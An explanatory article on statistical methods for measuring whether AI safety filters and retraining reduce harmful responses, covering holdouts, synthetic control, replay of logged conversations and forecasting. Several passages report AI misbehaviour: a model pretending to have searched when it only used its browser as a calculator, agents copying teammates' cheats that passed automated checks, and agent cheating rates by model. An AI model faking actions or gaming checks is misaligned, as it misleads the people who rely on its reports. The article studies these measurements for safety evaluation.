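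The same holdout would measure the filter's immediate effect quickly. If the unfiltered rate is 16 per 10,000 and harmful responses are independent of one another, one week of data gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.8 per 10,000. Most of the 36,000 would therefore come from continuing the holdout to learn whether the effect lasts. For a severe harm that occurs once in a million requests, the holdout would produce about one case a week. That is too few to measure the effect quickly, and even one case may be unacceptable.

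Meta, Facebook's parent company, exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement so that it can measure what enforcement achieves, according to *Integrity holdouts*, a policy page updated in March 2026. It still acts on that content within 28 days, and it never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. An undated version of the page sets the limit at 7 days. With either limit, Meta can measure how many people see a post before it acts, but not how users behave two years later.

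A holdout is also less likely to wrong anyone while the operator is unsure whether the safety measure does more good than harm. A new filter may block a nurse who asks about drug overdoses, or push users towards a less careful product, so the people without it are not clearly worse off. This defence of the holdout weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up, so the operator should decide before the launch what result would end the holdout. The operator could also ask business customers for permission and randomise only among those who agree. The comparison would still be fair, although the result might not apply to customers who refused.

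### Random waves that still protect the riskiest deployments first

An operator that stages its rollout already leaves some deployments waiting for the safety measure. If it draws the order at random, each wave is a fair sample of the fleet, and the deployments still waiting are a fair comparison. Sierra Leone's government chose the first districts for its medicine-forecasting system at random. But a purely random order would leave some of the most abused deployments waiting until the last wave.

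The operator can reduce this drawback by grouping deployments by risk and giving the riskier group a higher chance of being in the first wave. In this invented example, the filter halves the rate of harmful responses in every deployment.

| Risk group | Deployments | In wave 1 | Rate per 10,000 with the filter | Rate per 10,000 while waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 80 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
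| Low | 300 | 60 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Within each risk group, the deployments that got the filter first were chosen at random, so the analyst can compare filtered and waiting deployments in each group and weight the two differences by group size. This gives an average effect of ¼ × (−15) + ¾ × (−5) = −7.5. Comparing all filtered deployments with all waiting ones would make the filter seem to do almost nothing (averages of 10.7 and 11.5), because four fifths of the riskiest deployments got the filter straight away, in wave 1.

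The comparison still ends with the last wave. To measure longer-term effects, the operator could leave a few low-risk deployments out of every wave.

### Keeping the old version running

Holdouts also take engineering time. Engineers can withhold a filter fairly easily by switching it off for some deployments, but withholding retraining is harder because the operator has to keep serving the old model and fixing its faults. Sigerson and colleagues mention the complexity and maintenance of holdouts, and the disadvantage to users who are denied a better product. For these reasons, companies usually reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes.

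Some companies have kept random comparison groups for years. In 2016, Twitter began leaving a group of users on a feed that put the newest posts first, and researchers published results from that group in 2022. Cunningham and colleagues note that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed, and that the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 percent higher. The ranked feed also included measures to improve quality, so a long-running holdout can measure something close to safety.

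But Twitter's engineers kept changing the ranked feed during those years. A comparison like this measures the combined effect of every change since the holdout began, so it cannot isolate any one of them. An operator that wants to measure the effect of its filter alone has to give the holdout group every other update. Even then, the groups can influence each other through training. If the next model learns from conversations that the filter has shaped, the holdout group's model changes too.

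### When users affect one another

Random assignment does not help if treating one user changes another's outcome. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (Abadie and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests higher pay. If it raises pay for half the drivers in a city, they work longer hours and take passengers from the other half. The comparison then exaggerates the effect, because the drivers on the old pay do worse than they would have without the test.

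The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups whose members affect one another. The ride-hailing company would assign cities instead of drivers, and an AI operator would assign workspaces instead of users. Colleagues who share prompts would then all have the filter or all lack it. If attackers move between workspaces, the operator may have to randomise regions or countries.

However, randomising larger groups leaves fewer units to randomise. Abadie and Zhao point out that a company may operate in too few cities for randomisation to make the treated and untreated cities comparable. Testing higher pay for drivers across many cities can also be expensive, and drivers may be upset if the company later withdraws it.

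If even countries affect one another, the operator can use a switchback design, turning the filter on and off for the whole fleet on a random schedule. For example, it could divide eight weeks into 28 pairs of days and toss a coin for each pair to decide which day has the filter. A two-week wave of attacks would then affect about as many filtered days as unfiltered ones.

This design works only if the filter's effect fades quickly. Someone who gets blocked on Monday may try again on Tuesday, when the filter is off, which makes Tuesday look worse than a normal unfiltered day. The analyst can discard the first hours after each switch, but can't use alternating days to measure how attackers adapt over a year. The design also leaves everyone unprotected half the time. In the fleet with 100 million weekly requests, this would allow about 35,000 extra harmful responses a week, compared with 700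 for the 1 percent holdout. It is much better suited to a filter for minor nuisances, or a test in one small region, than to a filter for serious harm.

### Synthetic control inside an experiment

When the operator can randomise only a few large units, chance differences between them matter again, and synthetic control can reduce the error they cause. Bottmer and colleagues tested this with average wages in 50 American states over 40 years. They picked one state at random, pretended it had received a treatment in the final year, and estimated the effect, which should have been zero. The table gives the results on a log scale.

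| Estimator | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated state minus the average of the others | 0 | 0.105 |
| Standard synthetic control | −0.007 | 0.051 |
| Modified synthetic control | 0 | 0.048 |

Both versions of synthetic control cut the typical error by more than half. But the standard version was slightly biased, even though the choice of state was random.

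The three deployments in the first worked example show where this bias comes from. Without the filter, their week 4 rates would have been 13 for donor A, 22 for donor B and 16 for C. Suppose the operator draws one of them at random and the filter has no effect. If it draws C, the blend of A and B predicts 16, so the error is zero. If it draws A or B, the best match is C alone, so the error is −3 for A and +6 for B. The average error over the three possible draws is +1.

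The errors don't cancel because the deployments serve as donors unequally often. Over the three draws, C has a total weight of 2, A has ⅔ and B has ⅓. The average error is

(1/N) Σⱼ Yⱼ (1 − total weight on j as a donor),

which is always zero if every total equals one. The modified estimator fits the weights for all possible draws together and imposes that condition. It therefore keeps the main advantage of a randomised experiment, which is that the estimate is right on average whatever the outcomes are.

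Meeting the condition raises the typical error in this example from 3.9, for standard synthetic control, to 5.6. With only three deployments, the best weights that satisfy the condition are equal, so the modified estimator is the simple difference in means. Bottmer and colleagues expect the largest gains when the history is long relative to the number of units.

Abadie and Zhao also use synthetic control to choose which units to treat. They argue that an estimate that would be right on average over many random draws does little to reassure a company that gets only one draw. Suppose an operator deploys a model in six countries, with rates of 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 harmful responses per 10,000, and wants to test a filter in two of them. A random draw might pick the countries with rates of 20 and 24. Their average of 22 is higher than the rate in any remaining country, so no weighted average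 of those countries can match it.

Their method avoids such draws by choosing two sets of weights before the experiment. The weights wⱼ define a blend of countries that will get the filter, and the weights vⱼ define a blend that will not. In the simplest version, the operator minimises

‖X̄ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼ‖² + ‖X̄ − Σⱼ vⱼXⱼ‖²,

where Xⱼ contains country j's past rates and other traits, and X̄ is their average across all the countries. Each set of weights must be non-negative and sum to one, no country can be in both blends, and the operator can cap the number of treated countries. In the example, it could filter the countries with 12 and 16 and compare them with those at 8 and 20. Both pairs average 14, the same as all six countries together, so the result estimates the effect on the whole fleet instead of only on the treated countries.

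This design gives up the protection of random assignment. Abadie and Zhao's 2021 draft justifies it with a factor model, which now has to describe outcomes with the filter as well as without it. With 400 deployments, a random draw is simpler and needs no such model, but with six countries it does so little to balance the groups that relying on the model may be less risky.

The operator can recover part of what it gives up by tossing a coin to decide which pair of countries gets the filter, since the two blends match equally well whichever pair is chosen. Any error caused by a difference between the pairs is then equally likely to be positive or negative. But with only two possible assignments, a placebo test based on the coin toss could never give a p-value below one half.

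## The case for comparisons that need no untreated deployment

Deployments still waiting for a safety measure, neighbouring countries and random holdouts all provide outcomes that the measure did not affect. An operator that has already applied the measure to all its deployments may have none of these. Some analysts think such an operator should stop looking for donors, because a weighted average of bad donors often still produces a precise estimate.

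*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) makes this case for model upgrades that reach everyone on the same day. Such an upgrade affects some users more than others, so researchers can compare users who all have the new version. The old model usually still exists too, so engineers can run it again and compare its answers with the new model's.

### Unequal exposure within one version

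If a new version is much better at coding and only slightly better at fiction, programmers gain more from it than novelists do. Tribbia, who works at Google, uses this difference to estimate how answer quality affects use of the product:

1. Raters score each version's answers in each category of task.
2. The analyst averages those scores for each user, weighting each category by its share of the user's requests in an early period.
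3. The analyst subtracts the average for all users of that version.
4. A regression tests whether users with higher remaining scores are more active than other users of the same version. It controls for the version, the week, subscription type and earlier activity.

User i's exposure to version v is Σₖ wᵢₖqₖᵥ minus the average of that sum over all users, where qₖᵥ is the version's score in category k and wᵢₖ is that category's share of the user's early requests. The shares stay fixed at their early values because users may move towards tasks that the model has become better at. Comparing users of the same version removes the effect of a launch campaign, provided the campaign affects them all equally.

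Tribbia tested the estimator on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks, with three model versions and a true effect of 1 on the log-odds of being active. The estimates recovered 81 to 88 percent of that effect. Leaving out the version controls reduced this to 63 percent, and using current task shares instead of early ones reduced it to 62 percent. When Tribbia shuffled the exposure scores among users, the estimated effect disappeared, as it should.

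Tribbia attributes the shortfall to noise in the task shares and corrects for it by dividing each estimate by 0.861, the average correlation between users' early and later shares. The correction worked for active days but overshot for the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | True effect | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Session length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
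| Chance of leaving | −0.60 | −0.82 | −0.95 |

For session length, the corrected 95 percent interval excluded the true value. Tribbia concludes that the right correction depends on the outcome and the type of regression. An operator with real data would not know the true effect, so it could not tell from the results whether the correction had helped.

A larger problem is that the scores may hardly capture the upgrade at all. In the simulation, the coding score rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. Consider two users who make only these kinds of request, and subtract the average of the two:

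| User | Score with old version | Score with new version | Old score minus average | New score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% writing | 3.36 | 4.28 | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 20% coding, 80% writing | 2.93 | 3.90 | −0.21 | −0.19 |

Both users gained more than 0.9 points, but subtracting the average removes nearly all of that gain. The remainder is mostly a lasting difference between people who code and people who write. The estimate is therefore right only if the two groups would otherwise have been equally active, after allowing for the controls. Tribbia acknowledges that the estimate would be biased if, for example, software engineers' use was already growing at a different rate, but reports no simulation with such a difference.

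### Adapting the estimator to a safety filter

For a safety filter, an analyst can reduce this problem by comparing changes in each deployment's rate of harmful responses instead of the rates themselves. The analyst can run the filter on stored conversations, as in the earlier malware example, to count the harmful responses it would remove in each category. Weighting those counts by a deployment's earlier mix of requests gives the filter's expected benefit for that deployment.

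Suppose the filter removes 20 harmful responses per 10,000 coding requests and none from writing requests. A new jailbreak adds 5 per 10,000 in every deployment during the week of the launch. The last column shows what would happen if the filter also discouraged abuse in general, lowering every rate by another 3 per 10,000.

| Share of coding requests | Expected removals per 10,000 | Change in rate | Change if the filter also discourages abuse |
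|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | −11 | −14 |
| 50% | 10 | −5 | −8 |
| 20% | 4 | +1 | −2 |

In both scenarios, the rate falls by one more for each additional expected removal. Multiplying this slope of −1 by the average of 10 expected removals gives an estimated effect of −10. This is correct in the first scenario, where a before-and-after comparison would have given −5. In the second, the true effect is −13, and the estimator misses the fall of 3 that all deployments share because it cannot distinguish it from a jailbreak that was weaker by 3.

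Tribbia notes that an equal improvement in every category cancels out when the analyst subtracts the average, and presents this as harmless because the differences between users remain. It is harmless for estimating how much an extra point of quality matters, but an operator that wants the total effect of retraining could miss most of it if the new model is safer in every category.

A shock that affects deployments unevenly can also bias the estimate. If the jailbreak worked only on coding requests and added 10 per 10,000 of them, the three changes would be −8, −5 and −2. The rate would then fall by only half a response for each one the filter was expected to remove, so the filter would look half as effective as it is.

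### Running the same requests through both versions

Replay compares the old and new versions on the same logged requests instead of on different users. The operator has both versions answer each request and grades the answers. Because the requests are identical, a school holiday or a new jailbreak cannot explain a difference in the grades. Nobody receives the replayed answers, so replay doesn't leave users unprotected as a holdout does. If the safety measure is a filter that checks finished answers, the operator can store and grade the answers it blocks without regenerating anything.

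Let R(version, period) be the rate of harmful responses when a version answers the requests from a period. The total change after a launch is

R(new, after) − R(old, before) = [R(new, before) − R(old, before)] + [R(new, after) − R(new, before)].

Replay measures the first bracket, the change in responses to fixed requests. The second bracket is the change in the requests themselves, and the new version may have caused some of that change.

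The largest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they graded real traffic the same way to check their predictions. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

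The table shows some of the results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, as harmful replies per 100,000.

| Category | Real traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 → 110.2 | 100.3 → 92.1 |

Across three upgrades and nine categories of prohibited content, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

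The predicted rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

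To find the source of such errors, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and requests were the same as in real traffic, so any large difference in the results had to come from the replay system. This works like a placebo test, and it showed that the replay system caused most of the largest errors. Without the replay system's faults, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator can limit the effect of such faults by replaying both versions on the same system, instead of comparing the new version's replayed answers with the old version's logged ones.

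Replay also needs many conversations to measure rare harms. OpenAI does not expect its system to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million replayed messages would contain only about five cases.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private logs, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimated misalignment rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates in 95 percent of cases. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to AI agents than for the other categories. Public logs may therefore be enough to detect a large change in ordinary chat, but not to measure a modest one.

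### ChatGPT's update for sensitive conversations

A 2025 safety update shows how much the choice of requests matters. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress and released it on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared the new model with the 15 August version. For each of three topics, it reported scores on a fixed set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations and an estimate for real traffic. The table converts the scores into failure rates.

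| Topic | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Reduction in test failures | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The fixed tests compare the two versions on the same conversations, so changes in what users ask cannot explain the difference. But OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the size of the improvement may not apply to ordinary ones. The estimates for real traffic include ordinary conversations, but OpenAI does not describe a comparison group. The company also added access to crisis hotlines and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the estimates may combine the effects of several measures with changes in how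 people used ChatGPT.

The effect is also hard to measure. Only about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects them can change its figures substantially. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Replaying a random sample of August's sensitive conversations through both versions of the model, and scoring the replies with the same grader, would have isolated the effect of retraining more clearly.

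Replay can also detect a safety measure's drawbacks, such as worse everyday responses. When OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time, it compared everyday responses with and without them and found that users had no meaningful preference.

### What replay misses

Replaying logged requests through a new version of a system does not show how users would react to the change. If a new filter blocks a request, the person may rephrase it, give up or move to another product, but the log contains only what they wrote to the old version.

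In an experiment reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), about half of the gain from a better image generator came from how people wrote their prompts. The experiment asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing at least ten prompts, and randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting produced closer matches than DALL-E 2 users, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 improved the match by only 0.0084. The rest of the gain came from the prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3, which were 24 percent longer on average.

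Replay therefore showed only about half of the improvement, even though participants had at most 25 minutes to adapt. These participants were trying to help the model succeed. People who want harmful answers would instead adapt to get around a filter, so replay would overstate the filter's benefit.

The OpenAI study found smaller effects from changes in requests, but GPT-5.4 was a routine upgrade that gave most users little reason to change what they asked. Those results may not apply to a filter that blocks people outright.

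Long conversations create a related problem. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply, so the earlier replies all came from the old model. If the new version had refused at the third message, the user might never have sent the tenth, so replaying the tenth may measure behaviour in a conversation that would not have happened. In Williams and colleagues' preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions, but they do not report testing this for a filter.

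Replay is hardest for agents that take many actions. Suppose a coding agent originally opened one file, and the new version tries to open another. The log doesn't contain the second file's contents, which may have changed since. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the operator wants to measure. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used the company's coding agent.

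Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This makes replay more promising for coding agents, but a realistic-looking session can still lead the agent to a different outcome than real use would have.

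### Forecasting from the fleet's own history

A forecast can include the effects of users adapting, because it compares the rate after the launch with the rate that the fleet's history would have predicted. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, propose a version for policies that reach everyone. The analyst forecasts each unit's outcome from its own past, for example by fitting a straight line, and then averages the differences between the actual outcomes and the forecasts:

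(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ),

where Ŷᵢₜ is the forecast for unit i. The individual forecasts can be inaccurate as long as their errors average out to zero. This means that a short history can be enough, even if each deployment's rate drifts unpredictably, provided the drifts are largely unrelated.

Forecasts also work when deployments affect one another. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, consider policies whose side effects reach every unit in unknown ways, so that no untreated unit is a clean comparison. A forecast can still identify the average effect on the whole population. They expect this to work mainly in the short term, because the outcome without the policy must remain stable and predictable.

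In the first worked example, the treated deployment's rate was 12, 14 and 13 in the first three weeks, and 9 in the fourth, after the filter started. Without the filter, the rate would have risen to 16 in the fourth week.

| Forecasting rule | Forecast for week 4 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past | 13 | −4 |
| Straight line | 14 | −5 |
| Quadratic curve | 9 | 0 |
| True value | 16 | −7 |

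No rule based on those three weeks could have predicted the wave of attacks in week 4. Adding more deployments does not help if the attacks reach all of them. Suppose 400 deployments have independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 4, so the standard error of their average is 4/√400 = 0.2. If a new jailbreak adds 3 to every rate, the estimate is wrong by 3, which is fifteen times the standard error.

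A forecast can allow for a school holiday if the history includes earlier ones, and a shock to a few deployments has little effect on the average. The forecast fails when a sudden shock reaches most of the fleet after the launch and nothing in the earlier data predicts it. Botosaru and colleagues rule out such shocks by assumption. They suggest a placebo test with earlier start dates, but if the earlier weeks were quiet, passing it is weak evidence of how the forecast would perform during an attack.

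In real deployments, the rate of misbehaviour can change a lot without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared the weekly variation within each deployment with the changes from one model to the next. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the weekly variation was larger, though the largest changes between models exceeded the largest variation within deployments. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes to the model's instructions, but it still suggests that a forecast from past rates could miss a modest safety improvement.

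### When replay and a forecast disagree

Suppose a fleet has 13 harmful responses per 10,000 requests before a filter starts and 9 afterward. If the earlier rate was stable, a forecast would put it at 13 without the filter, so the estimated effect is −4. Replaying the earlier requests with the filter gives a rate of 6, so the estimated effect is −7. The estimates may differ because users learned to get around the filter or because an unrelated jailbreak spread that week.

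The operator can investigate by running the new requests through the old version. If the rate without the filter is 16, the filter removes 7 from current traffic, which fits the explanation that a new jailbreak made requests more dangerous. If the rate is 13, the filter removes only 4, which suggests that users are now phrasing harmful requests in ways the filter misses.

A rate of 16 would not be conclusive, though, because blocked users might have sent the same harmful request several times, which would also raise the share of dangerous requests. The operator could check for this by counting repeated attempts from the same account, but would miss the people who switched accounts.

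## Whether any deployment is a valid donor

Replay misses how users adapt to a filter, and a forecast misses a sudden wave of attacks. A comparison with unfiltered deployments can account for both, but only if those deployments are valid donors. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, list the method's standard assumptions. For a fleet, they amount to four conditions:

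- The donor is untreated. It gets neither the safety measure nor a similar one while the comparison lasts.
- Treatment elsewhere does not affect the donor.
- The donor faces the same shocks as the treated deployments, such as new jailbreaks and school holidays.
- Together with other donors, it can form a weighted average that matches the treated deployments before the measure starts.

### Donors that are only partly untreated

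An operator can check in its own records whether a deployment waiting for the filter lacks it. This is harder to check for other companies' products, because two of them may use the same model and get the same measure on the same day. For example, Anthropic runs automated safety checks on every user request to its Claude Fable models. If a bank's assistant and a game company's chatbot both used Fable, both would be treated, even if neither company had changed anything.

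Some deployments have only part of a safety measure. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. It could serve as a donor for evaluating the safeguards it lacks, but not the ones it has.

Rival companies can also introduce similar measures. Suppose an operator's filter removes 7 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, and a rival adds one that removes 4 in the same month. If that rival is the only donor, the estimated reduction is 3 instead of 7. Abadie and colleagues dropped eleven states from their tobacco study for this reason. They could look up each state's laws and taxes, but a rival may not announce every change to its filters.

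### When the measure changes the donors' outcomes

A donor without the filter can still feel its effects. Let γⱼ be the filter's effect on donor j, which ought to be zero. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, show that if the weights would otherwise predict the counterfactual exactly, the estimate is

τ − Σⱼ wⱼγⱼ,

where τ is the true effect on the treated deployment. The bias can go in either direction. The table gives changes in harmful responses per 10,000 requests and assumes that the filter affects every donor equally.

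| | Effect on treated deployments | Effect on donors | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| 30 percent of the benefit leaks to donors | −7 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
| Misuse moves to donors | −5 | +2 | −7 |

The filter's benefit can spread to the donors if, for example, attackers give up on the whole product after being blocked in one workspace. The comparison then makes the filter look less effective than it is. If misuse moves to the donors instead, as in the earlier malware example, the comparison counts the same harm twice, once as a fall in the treated deployments and once as a rise in the donors. The estimate is −7, the same as with clean donors, although the filter removed only 5 from the treated deployments. If the two groups have equal traffic, the net reduction is only 3 for every 10,000 requests in the treated group.

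Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks had this kind of side effect. According to *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025), the tax cut purchases in the city, but purchases in neighbouring areas rose, probably because people left the city to shop. Users can switch between AI products even more easily.

Leakage is a particular concern for AI agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether agents copy one another's cheating, defined as passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating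 neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Agents influencing each other in both directions could explain some of the last difference, but other experiments changed only the label on the cheat, so their results show an effect of what agents saw. If a safety measure stopped half the agents on a project from cheating, the other half would see fewer cheats and probably cheat less too, which would make them poor donors. Separating them afterward might not help, because 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record. An analyst should therefore treat all agents that share a record as one unit.

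Choosing donor weights by fit can make interference worse. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, note that if spillovers follow the same channels as shared shocks, synthetic control may favour the donors that cause the most bias. Two tutoring products with many of the same teenage users would have similar histories, so each would get a large weight in the other's comparison, even though a teenager blocked by one can easily try the other.

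### Correcting for interference

The simplest remedy is to drop every donor that the measure might affect. This requires knowing which donors those are, and the remaining ones may match the treated deployment badly. In a study of German reunification, Austria had a weight of 0.42 in the synthetic West Germany, but reunification may have affected Austria's economy too. Di Stefano and Mellace found that dropping Austria more than doubled the synthetic version's typical error before reunification.

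Their own method keeps such donors and corrects for the effect on them. It builds a synthetic control for each affected donor as well as for the treated unit, then solves for all the effects together. Suppose that no outside shocks occur in this invented example, so the rates change only because of the filter:

| Deployment | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated deployment | 10 | 3 |
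| Affected donor | 14 | 11.9 |
| Clean donor A | 6 | 6 |
| Clean donor B | 18 | 18 |

The treated deployment's synthetic control is half the affected donor and half A. It comes to 8.95 after the launch, so the uncorrected estimate is 3 − 8.95 = −5.95. The affected donor's own synthetic control is half the treated deployment and half B, which comes to 10.5. Its uncorrected estimate is +1.4, so the filter appears to have made that donor worse. If θ is the true effect on the treated deployment and γ the effect on the affected donor, then

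−5.95 = θ − ½γ and 1.4 = γ − ½θ.

The solution is θ = −7 and γ = −2.1. The correction recovers both effects, including the leak of 30 percent.

The corrected comparison is mathematically the same as one that uses only clean donors, here two thirds of A and one third of B. Affected donors still help choose the weights, because their pre-launch histories are usable. In the German example, the corrected weights fitted the past much better than weights refitted without Austria. However, the method cannot make up for a lack of clean donors, and it becomes unstable when affected units have large weights in one another's synthetic controls. If the treated deployment and an affected donor each have a weight of 0.9 in the other's synthetic control, the correction multiplies errors in the two fits by 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

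A simpler version replaces each affected donor with a synthetic control made only from clean donors. *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) proposes a similar procedure for "cleaning" donors before the final fit. This avoids the instability, but it works only if the clean donors can match every affected donor.

Cao and Dowd's estimator also needs prior knowledge of how the effects spread. If the analyst specifies which donors are affected and lets the size of each effect vary, at least one donor must be unaffected. If the measure affects every donor equally, the estimator cannot separate the effect on the treated unit from the effect on the donors. Training every deployment's next model on conversations from filtered deployments could create this problem, as it could for a holdout.

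If the measure affects every possible donor, the analyst can assume more about how its effects spread, for example that they shrink with distance along a known type of curve. Geography makes this plausible for cigarette sales. When Cao and Dowd reanalysed the California tobacco law, they found signs of spillovers even among the 38 states that Abadie and colleagues had kept as donors. Their estimates of the law's effect were smaller than the original ones for the first four years, possibly because California's tax had changed cigarette sales in neighbouring Nevada, which had a large weight in the synthetic control. AI deployments have no obvious equivalent of distance, though an operator could try the share of accounts that two deployments have in common.

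*A novel method for synthetic control with interference* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, which does not require the analyst to know which donors are affected. It estimates each unit's sensitivity to shared shocks from the pre-period, then treats units with unusual later changes as outliers. The method needs a long series before and after the intervention, and at least half of all units, plus one more for each different shared shock, must be unaffected. With 400 deployments and three such shocks, at least 203 would have to be unaffected. Treated deployments do not count as unaffected, so an operator that had put its filter in 300 of them could not use this method.

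*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) instead uses data from before the intervention to predict each donor's outcomes afterward. The analyst can exclude donors whose outcomes differ from the prediction, and calculate how large the bias could be if that choice was wrong. In a fleet, however, a new jailbreak could also make a donor's outcomes differ from the prediction. Excluding that donor might remove evidence of what the jailbreak would have done to the treated deployments.

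### Finding a blend that matches

Even clean donors help little if no weighted average of them matches the treated unit. Cheating rates published in December 2026 show how this can happen with rival models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for several of the models, including the two highest.

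| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose OpenAI introduces a measure against cheating in Astra, and an analyst wants to use the other four models as donors. The lowest rate among them is 4.1 percent, so no average of them can match Astra's 0.8 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash can't be matched either, because its rate is above 50.9 percent, the highest among the others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, would be a much closer match for Astra, but OpenAI would probably apply the same measure to both models, so Sol might not stay untreated.

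An estimator that can extrapolate would match Astra's rate, but its prediction might not be sensible. Wang, Frauen and colleagues warn that augmented synthetic control, which adds a regression-based correction to the weighted average, can give a counterfactual outside the range of the donors. In a simple extrapolation, a weight of about 1.85 on Fable and −0.85 on Neon reproduces Astra's 0.8 percent. If Neon's rate then rose from 8 to 10 percent and Fable's stayed the same, the predicted rate for Astra would be −0.9 percent, which is impossible.

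Fable itself is easy to match, since its rate lies between the others. About 54 percent Astra and 46 percent Neon gives 4.1 percent. So does about 93 percent Astra and 7 percent Grok. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has the same rate on its own. These blends would predict very different things if one of the donors changed:

| Donors for Fable | Rate now | If Neon's rate halves | If Grok's rate halves |
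|---|---|---|---|
| 54% Astra, 46% Neon | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 93% Astra, 7% Grok | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

If Google halved Neon's rate while nothing happened to Fable, the first blend would make Fable seem 1.8 points worse than it should be. A match on one value doesn't show whether models move together over time. To find out, an analyst would need past results on the same tests, covering a period that includes some shocks.

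Some of the apparent agreement between Opus 5.5 and Fable could also be chance, because Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The freeCodeCamp tutorial had a similar problem with noisy workspaces, although its donors were untreated and nothing interfered with them.

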